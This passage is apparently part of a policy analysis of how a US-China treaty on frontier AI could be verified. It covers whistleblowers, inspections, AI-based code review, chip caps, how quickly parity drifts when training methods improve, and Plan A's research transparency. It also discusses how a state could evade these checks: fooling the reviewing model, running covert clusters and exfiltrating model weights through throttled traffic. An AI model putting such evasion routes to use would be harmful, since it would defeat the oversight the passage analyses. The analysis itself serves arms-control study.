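To protect informants, Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit a building secured by the inspectors, each for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported anything. Each employee would read the employer's declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. China reportedly requires some AI researchers to get approval before any trip abroad, a practice it would have to change to accept the asylum provisions. The draft explicitly counts restricting a whistleblower's movement as retaliation.

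Interviews with researchers could reveal inconsistencies even if none of them intends to report a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. But researchers can lie, and lie detectors are a poor way to catch them. The CIA and NSA require their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable for screening.

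Inspectors search for the records that research usually leaves behind, such as notes, code and experiment logs. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever demanded one. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each state and requires access within 24 hours, but the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. As long as the United States and China are the Council's only members, either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories.

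Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways of finding covert AI projects. These projects give intelligence agencies less to look for than past weapons programmes did, because their only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centres, and research needs relatively few chips.

### Auditors and records at declared laboratories

Known AI developers are easier to check because inspectors can ask for access to particular people and files. Scher's main options vary widely in how much they would reveal:

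| Mechanism | What inspectors would see | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident auditors | Daily work in the laboratory | US regulators have kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 | Auditors from a rival state could learn valuable methods |
| Code review by AI | Suspected violations in code, logs and documents | Software that scans code for bugs and security flaws | Inspectors must know that the review covers everything and that nobody has fooled the reviewing model |
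| Registration of research plans | What researchers intend to do | Ethics review and clinical trials | It is hard to predict what research will lead to |
| Review before publication | Finished results | US secrecy orders on patents | Some computer scientists develop their work in public |
| Signed statements from several employees | Promises that no banned work is under way | Executives' personal certification of US company accounts | A skilled violator could easily get false signatures |
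| Records on request | Meeting notes, code changes and chip use | Chemical Weapons Convention inspections | Weaker evidence than resident auditors could gather |

Nuclear inspections are a weaker precedent for AI audits than they appear. Inspectors at American nuclear power plants work for their own government and check equipment whose design they already know. An auditor at an AI laboratory might work for a rival government, and would have to recognise a new training method among thousands of routine code changes.

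Registration would mainly help honest researchers avoid breaking the rules by accident. It would also leave dishonest ones with fewer excuses, because running an unregistered project would itself be a violation. Under a parity agreement, though, a competitor would learn from the registered plans which ideas a laboratory thinks are promising.

Automated code review is the most promising of these options, since a machine could examine everything and report only suspected violations. Scher also prefers automated methods for declared organisations. However, the two states would have to agree on which model to use for the review and trust that neither had tampered with it.

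### Reviewing the methods used on monitored chips

A secret group might invent a better training method on a few chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If inspectors monitor all the large clusters, they could detect the method there. Scher proposes that operators submit their training code so that inspectors or their software can check it for unfamiliar techniques. The MIRI draft would enforce this mechanism through its approved list.

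He cites no direct precedent for such a review. A related proposal is to classify what chips are doing from signs such as power draw. This has a closer precedent, because cloud providers already look for customers who are secretly mining cryptocurrency. Neither check would work at a data centre that inspectors hadn't found. Code review is also less useful for parity than for a halt, because an unfamiliar method is evidence of a violation under a halt but may be legal under parity.

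Inspectors would also need to monitor models after training, because trained models can do research. According to the draft, existing models weren't capable enough in August 2025 for this to matter much. A year later, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research. An agreement signed now would therefore need to cover much more of what chips are used for.

AI companies already use automatic classifiers to detect some kinds of misuse, and Scher thinks they could easily extend them to detect AI research. Proving to a rival that the classifiers cover every relevant chip would be much harder. An alternative is to let chips run only approved models, but the closest precedent, copy protection for films and software, has a poor record. Monitoring AI agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

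### How many chips an invention needs

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who also helped to write the MIRI draft, tested whether limits on chips alone would stop researchers from developing better methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and worked out the total speed of the chips the researchers had used.

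| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 51 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up part of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |

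"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, used a single machine with eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. ZeRO needed many chips but hardly any operations, because it only had to show that the chips could share the work.

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or roughly 10^21. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed can perform that many operations in under four days.

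The MIRI draft would let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilization, such a cluster would take about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations. The limit would therefore seriously hinder training a large model but still allow many of the experiments used to develop one.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute the researchers used, because papers rarely report failed experiments. If a team tried ten ideas for every one that worked, it would have used ten times as much compute, though it could run the experiments one after another on the same chips. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and anything that closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret.

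Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount used has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the medians will reach about 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cap at those levels might then slow progress. But researchers with more chips tend to use more compute, so the trend doesn't show that new ideas need that much.

### Why large tests still matter

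Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Barnett acknowledges that testing an innovation at scale may take far more compute than inventing it, and only some of the papers he studied included such tests.

The Transformer shows why large tests matter. It took very little compute to invent, but its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run. A small secret group could have discovered it without learning how valuable it would become. Limits on chips therefore probably do more to stop people from finding out which ideas are best than to stop them from having good ideas.

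Barnett also concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have enough hardware for the current kind of innovation. His data support the narrower claim that researchers could have made many past advances with few chips. They don't show how much sooner a laboratory with more chips would have made those advances.

A ban on frontier research could slow progress even if some people break it. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. A fall to 10% would lengthen the 4.2 years calculated above to about 42 years if progress is proportional to effort, or to about 13 years if it is proportional to the square root of effort. Scher calls his estimate speculative, and it doesn't allow for AI agents that could replace the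 missing researchers.

### How far verification reaches beyond chips

Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues both expect states to rely mainly on chips to verify compliance, but they differ on how much people can contribute. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In principle, any one layer could be enough. The layers that rely on people could start soonest, because the technical ones still need a lot of research.

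The proposed system covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Running 2,000 chips for three months provides about 6,000 times as much chip time as running eight chips for four days, so a system designed to detect the larger project might not detect the smaller one.

Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about evidence from people. A state can show inspectors what a team is doing, but it can't easily show that no other team exists. They think whistleblower schemes could work in open settings, such as universities in free societies, but not in secret government projects. Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear how well the method works, since that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about how much a state should rely on such evidence when the stakes are high. Testimony can make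 a violation riskier for the state that attempts it, but a lack of testimony doesn't prove that the state is complying.

Combining checks helps if they fail for different reasons. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a violator has a 20% chance of escaping one check and a 5% chance of escaping another. If the two checks are independent, the chance of escaping both is 1%. But interviews and whistleblower programmes can both fail because the staff are loyal. If every violator who escaped the stricter check also escaped the other, the combined chance would still be 5%. Adding a check on chips would help more than adding another check on the same people.

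Methods are harder to inspect than chips because the code may be a developer's most valuable secret. Harack and colleagues suggest a register in which developers record a digital fingerprint of each algorithm, so that nobody can later swap it for another. A regulator in the developer's own country would examine the code and vouch for it publicly. If the algorithm turned out to break the rules, the regulator's credibility would suffer too. The treaty could also require developers to publish their registered code after a few years, when it would be less useful to competitors.

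Another of their proposals, which comes closer to measuring parity, is for inspectors to train small models with a secret algorithm on a known dataset and use the results to estimate how the algorithm's performance would improve with more compute. Two states that ran the same test could compare their algorithms without exchanging code. But the estimate would be least reliable for algorithms whose benefits appear only at large scale, and each state would have to trust that the other had submitted its best one.

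### Objections to research bans

A ban needs a boundary that researchers can recognise in advance, but many methods have more than one use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began partly as research into making AI follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots much more useful. Scher's catalogue deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should restrict. The MIRI draft would have the technical body rule on unclear cases and update the boundary as AI changes. This would work best for large training runs, where inspectors can compare the code with a list. A student with a new idea would get less guidance and may not know whether publishing it is a crime.

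American courts might also object to such restrictions. US law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if they don't work for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates freedom of speech. The government would have a harder case with AI research, because so much of it is already public.

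Critics can also object that a ban would prevent useful work. More efficient training methods and chips make AI cheaper and reduce the electricity it needs. Barnett accepts that restrictions would delay benefits as well as risks. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, and that even a 10% risk of extinction would justify the loss. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller has less reason to agree. The reply also does little to justify a ban whose only purpose is parity, since two states can be equal while both make progress.

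Exposing secrets is a more serious problem for parity than for a halt. A stolen training method has limited value during a halt because nobody may use it in a large run, but if competition continues, the thief can use it immediately. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors are to protect sensitive information, but the technical body must also pass everything it learns to both the United States and China. For approved training runs, that could include details of a company's code and data.

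Checking hardware exposes less of a developer's know-how than checking code. Harack and colleagues argue that an inspector who walks through a data centre would learn little beyond its layout and equipment. For code, they favour software that reports only whether it has found a violation. But even that result could reveal something about the developer's methods to a rival. The developer would also want to examine the test before running it, and seeing the whole test would make it easier to cheat.

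The mechanisms could also help governments repress people. Officials could use records of where every leading AI researcher works to target critics, and could search laboratories to harass them. Scher warns about political repression and the suppression of legitimate research, and Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Some of the options in Scher's catalogue are intrusive even when officials act in good faith, such as monitoring software on work computers and secure offices that ban personal phones.

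Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous to freedom, because superintelligence could give a handful of people unrivalled power. They also propose narrow legal authority, public reporting and oversight by several countries. But public reporting and outside oversight are weakest where the government already controls the courts and the press. China's new exit rules let officials ban people from leaving the country without a court order, and a treaty that required Beijing to track AI researchers would give it an international justification for more such bans. Whistleblower protection carries much less of this risk, because it gives researchers a way to report their government and somewhere safe to go afterwards.

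## Designing hardware parity around the inputs it cannot count

A gap can open between two states with equal chips if their methods improve at different rates, but copying limits its size. If the slower state can reproduce the leader's methods after six months, the leader's advantage settles at about 2.4-fold. Without copying, it could reach fourfold in two years and keep growing. Negotiators could accept the gap and review the chip caps regularly, lower the caps as methods improve, share the methods, or require each side to declare how it uses its chips and staff. Sharing would narrow the gap most, but it would require the largest concession from the leader.

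### How far equal chip stocks drift apart

Suppose states A and B start with the same chips and the same methods. A's methods improve sixfold a year, the central estimate for leading models, and B's improve threefold. If neither learns anything from the other, A's advantage after T years is

(6 / 3)^T = 2^T

That is fourfold after two years and 32-fold after five, although inspectors would still count the same number of chips on both sides.

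Now suppose B can reproduce any of A's methods after a lag of t years. B always has at least the methods that A had t years ago, so A's advantage can't exceed the progress A makes in that time:

largest gap = 6^t

B's own rate of invention affects only how long the gap takes to reach this size. The gap grows as 2^T until it equals 6^t, after about 2.6 times the lag.

| Copying lag | Gap once it settles | Time to reach it from a level start |
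|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 8 months |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 16 months |
| 12 months | 6 | 31 months |

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, which would imply a gap of 2.8. Some of that lag probably comes from China having fewer chips, so the gap in methods alone may be smaller.

The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that B uses either its own methods or A's. If B could add six months of its own improvements to what it copies, the gap would be only 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

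In other ways the formula is too optimistic. It assumes that B eventually copies everything, but some of A's progress may depend on private data or on skills that nobody has written down. If a fifth of A's progress, on a logarithmic scale, never reached B, the gap would widen by about 43% a year instead of settling. The formula also assumes that A's rate of progress stays the same. If AI researchers raised it to twelvefold a year, a six-month lag would amount to a 3.5-fold gap.

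Equal caps might also lengthen the lag. Once both sides have the same chips, better methods are the main legal way to get ahead, so each side has more reason to hide them.

Slowing the leader has the opposite effect. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits on American companies alone would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. If B relied entirely on copying and A's methods improved only threefold a year, a six-month lag would leave B's methods behind by a factor of 1.7.

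### Reviewing the caps on a schedule

The simplest response is to accept some error and renegotiate before it becomes too large. If the parties could tolerate a 1.5-fold gap and neither copied the other, they would have to renegotiate about every seven months, which is a short interval for companies that plan data centres years ahead.

A review also needs to be able to adjust the caps, because renewing equal caps would leave the gap unchanged. To offset A's 2.4-fold advantage in methods, the parties would have to allow B 2.4 times as many chips as A, which A's government would struggle to defend at home.

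The United States accepted a bargain of this kind in 1972, when a five-year agreement froze missile launchers at existing levels, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with 1,054. American negotiators could accept this partly because their missiles had begun to carry several warheads each, and the agreement didn't count warheads. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was deploying multiple-warhead missiles too, and it still had more launchers. Congress had already asked for equal levels in any later treaty. If an AI agreement gave B an extra allowance of chips, the allowance should expire at the next review unless B could show that it was still behind.

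B would then have a reason to appear less advanced than it is, for example by withholding its best model until the review was over. The parties would also need a rule for what happens if they can't agree on new caps. Keeping the old caps in force would let the side with better methods refuse to compromise, while letting them lapse would favor the side that can build chips faster.

The 30-day emergency procedure in MIRI's draft treaty would be faster, and MIRI says it also covers compute thresholds and the permitted size of unmonitored clusters. But it is meant to close loopholes in a halt, so it doesn't help determine how many chips would make two states equal.

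### Lowering the caps as methods improve

A falling cap can stop better methods from making both sides more capable, but it doesn't make them equally capable. The table compares what states A and B could each do after two years with what each could do at the start.

| Rule | State A | State B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap stays the same | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| Cap falls threefold a year | 4 | 1 | 4 |
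| Cap falls sixfold a year | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Cap stays the same, B copies after six months | 36 | 14.7 | 2.4 |

If the cap follows A's rate of progress, B ends up with a quarter of its original capacity because of A's advances. If it follows B's rate, A becomes four times as capable. The ratio improves only if A's best methods work poorly at small scale, as the Transformer's history suggests some would.

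The cuts would also be steep. If the cap fell by a factor of six each year, a state with 100,000 chips would have to cut to about 2,800 in two years. It could keep the rest for serving customers if the cap covered only research and training, but then inspectors would have to know what every chip was being used for.

### Plan A and shared methods

Sharing methods reduces the gap directly. If B learns A's methods as soon as A does, the lag is zero and the formula gives no gap.

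The most detailed proposal for sharing is Plan A, which the forecasters at the AI Futures Project recommend, rather than predict, in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In their scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, publish almost all AI research and put off superintelligence until 2040. The group expects dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier as a result.

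The deal starts with the two countries tracing existing chips through sales records, taking joint control of new supply and moving nearly all chips to data centres that the other's auditors can inspect. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, reports that the forecasters expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. They think a cheater would need more than a decade to build a decisively powerful AI with the missing 1.5%. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary, put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion.

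Both countries would then train better models under a shared limit on capability and raise that limit together. The limit would be a second protection against unequal methods, since a state with better methods still couldn't exceed it. It depends on testing how capable a model is, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) calls transparency the main mechanism of the plan. Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and network designs, and could run the same experiments. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement, describes how this would work. Research would take place in special data centres where companies keep their own machines and the public can rent time. Model weights and some of the training data would stay in a database that no person can read. Anyone could request the rest,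 and a public log would record everything that left.

To protect the weights, the data centre could limit its outgoing traffic to about one megabyte a second, which would still let it publish its methods. At that rate, a file of training code might take a second to send. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 12 days to steal if the thief could use the whole connection, or more than 30 years if the thief had to hide them in a thousandth of the traffic.

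The supplement compares this with two more secretive arrangements and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under each:

| Arrangement | Who sees new methods | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | People inside secure sites, while others read redacted reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave or send messages out | About 14% |

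The forecasters call these figures very rough and note that they aren't security experts. Even under total transparency, some progress would go unshared because it comes from large datasets that would stay private. If that unshared part were a third of progress on a logarithmic scale, a leader improving sixfold a year would still gain about 1.8-fold a year that others couldn't copy directly.

Publication would also weaken the incentive to race, since a company that found a better method would immediately have to give it to its competitors. That is why the forecasters expect leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan.

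Some critics think publishing methods is dangerous. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one argued that open publication had driven most past progress in AI, and that someone might publish a method efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware. He proposed letting only researchers with security clearances see advanced methods, and having American and Chinese laboratories host each other's researchers.

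Another participant replied that both governments would then learn of any such method and could use it secretly. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter secrecy if governments wanted it, but worried that it would prevent outsiders from judging whether AI systems were safe. The critic's arrangement could preserve parity nearly as well as publication, because the two rivals would still see each other's methods.

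### Less compute than the plan assumed

On 5 December 2026, the day after Kaplan published Anthropic's compute figures, backslashN argued that the figures undermine Plan A. Plan A treats publishing methods as safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If developers can train most frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, unmonitored chips could become dangerous much sooner, or might be dangerous already.

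Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the methods that became available in 2026 are three times as efficient. If so, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. A second reply accepted more of the objection and concluded that covert projects would be easier than the authors had modelled, so the pause couldn't last as long.

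Nesov's point is reassuring about small groups, but less so if methods improve quickly. A cluster of 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of its peak speed. If methods improved sixfold a year, then after about three and a half years the same cluster could get an equally good result from one year's work.

It is much less reassuring about a government. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100 equivalents for a secret project's stock, before allowing for the chance of detection. That many chips could perform 10^26 operations in about two days. A hidden stock of that size could already have supported such a run before Anthropic's disclosure, so the plan depends more on finding the chips and staying ahead of whoever has the chips that aren't found.

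The forecasters' strategy for staying ahead is to expand compute at monitored sites while regulators hold back new methods. They argue that covert projects can pick up published methods but not the extra chips. Davidson objects that this would pile up "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that companies could quickly turn to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. In their list of ideas for further work, also titled *Plan A*, the forecasters mention limiting chips instead of methods and concede that this would be easier to enforce.

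A participant in the discussion who worked on the scenario prefers that version, which he calls Plan A*, and thinks it might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would reduce the danger of a sudden collapse, but methods would keep improving, so states that wanted to stay equal would still need some way to share them.

### Declaring compute allocation and staff

In the least intrusive response, states keep their methods secret and declare a few figures that would show whether their AI development was speeding up. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies publish a breakdown of how they use their compute every two weeks. The main category is capabilities research, which covers experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that helps with these. Other categories include serving customers, safety work and idle chips. Each company would also describe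 about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, and an outside auditor would check the report.

In their examples, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it. If research output rises with the square root of compute, going from 20% to 66% would raise output about 1.8-fold. If the 6% error they expect from robust auditing means six percentage points, a company declaring 20% might be using 26%, which would raise its research output by 14%. An error of that size would be tolerable in a treaty that already accepts a 2.4-fold gap in methods.

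The United Nations' brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. That is more optimistic than Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate for checking computations inside data centres. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies using chips they don't own or mislabelling capabilities research.

A treaty could also count the technical staff at each named developer by job type. Staff numbers would help explain changes in compute use. If a developer moved half its chips from serving customers to research and hired 500 researchers in the same quarter, the rival state would have good reason to ask for an early review. But neither figure would reveal a better training method, and AI agents make the staff count less informative each year.

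Measuring results could reveal some of what these declarations miss. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, developers would pause at agreed levels of pretraining loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better methods and data lower the loss, as extra chips do, so two states could reach the same limit with different mixtures of inputs. Such a limit would not cover reinforcement learning, and it would require rival states to measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

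Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations check its measurements, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Such evaluators could make a company's declaration more credible to the American public. China would probably want some say in choosing them.

### Why either side might refuse to sign

Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both sides.

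An equal cap on chips would not necessarily satisfy China on this point. If China copies American methods with a constant lag, it never catches up, so it could comply for years and still be behind. But it would be better off than before. Suppose the United States had five times as many chips and a 2.8-fold advantage in methods, for a 14-fold advantage in total. Equal chips would cut that to 2.8-fold. Alexander thinks China would sign Plan A for a similar reason, since an enforced tie helps the state that is behind.

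States have accepted lower limits than their rivals in past treaties, but not permanently. In 1922 Japan agreed to three tons of large warships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States. In 1934, after both refused it equality, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. An AI agreement that let the slower side catch up over time, through shared methods or extra chips, might last longer than one that promised only to keep the gap from growing.

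The United States would see the same 14-fold example as giving up a countable fivefold advantage and keeping a 2.8-fold one that it can't count. Distillation or theft could shrink the remaining advantage, and sharing methods would give most of it away. Washington would have to believe that slowing the race was worth that loss.

Uncertainty makes this worse, because each government knows more about its own methods than about its rival's. If Washington eagerly offered equal chips, Beijing might infer that American methods were further ahead than it had thought, and a quick acceptance might make Washington suspect that China had found a way to need fewer chips. A small-model test of the kind Harack and colleagues suggest could reduce the suspicion before anyone signed.

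History also makes some Chinese observers wary. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist describes telling a counterpart in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union slowly built nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark can't establish Chinese policy, but it fits Salib's view that Beijing would look closely at who benefits in the long run.

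A threat to restrict trade works only if China believes it. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group writes that American technology controls could move towards deals with China or towards firm enforcement of chip restrictions, and expects something in between. If Washington might trade the controls away for other concessions, Beijing has less reason to make concessions on AI to avoid them. China also has more reason to wait if it can replace American chips with its own.

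Under MIRI's draft agreement, a state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and could still face sanctions or sabotage if it then raced towards superintelligence. Those terms would deter a state from signing, catching up and then leaving. But they would also make a state reluctant to join if it already suspected its rival of having better methods, because it couldn't keep its chips if it left.
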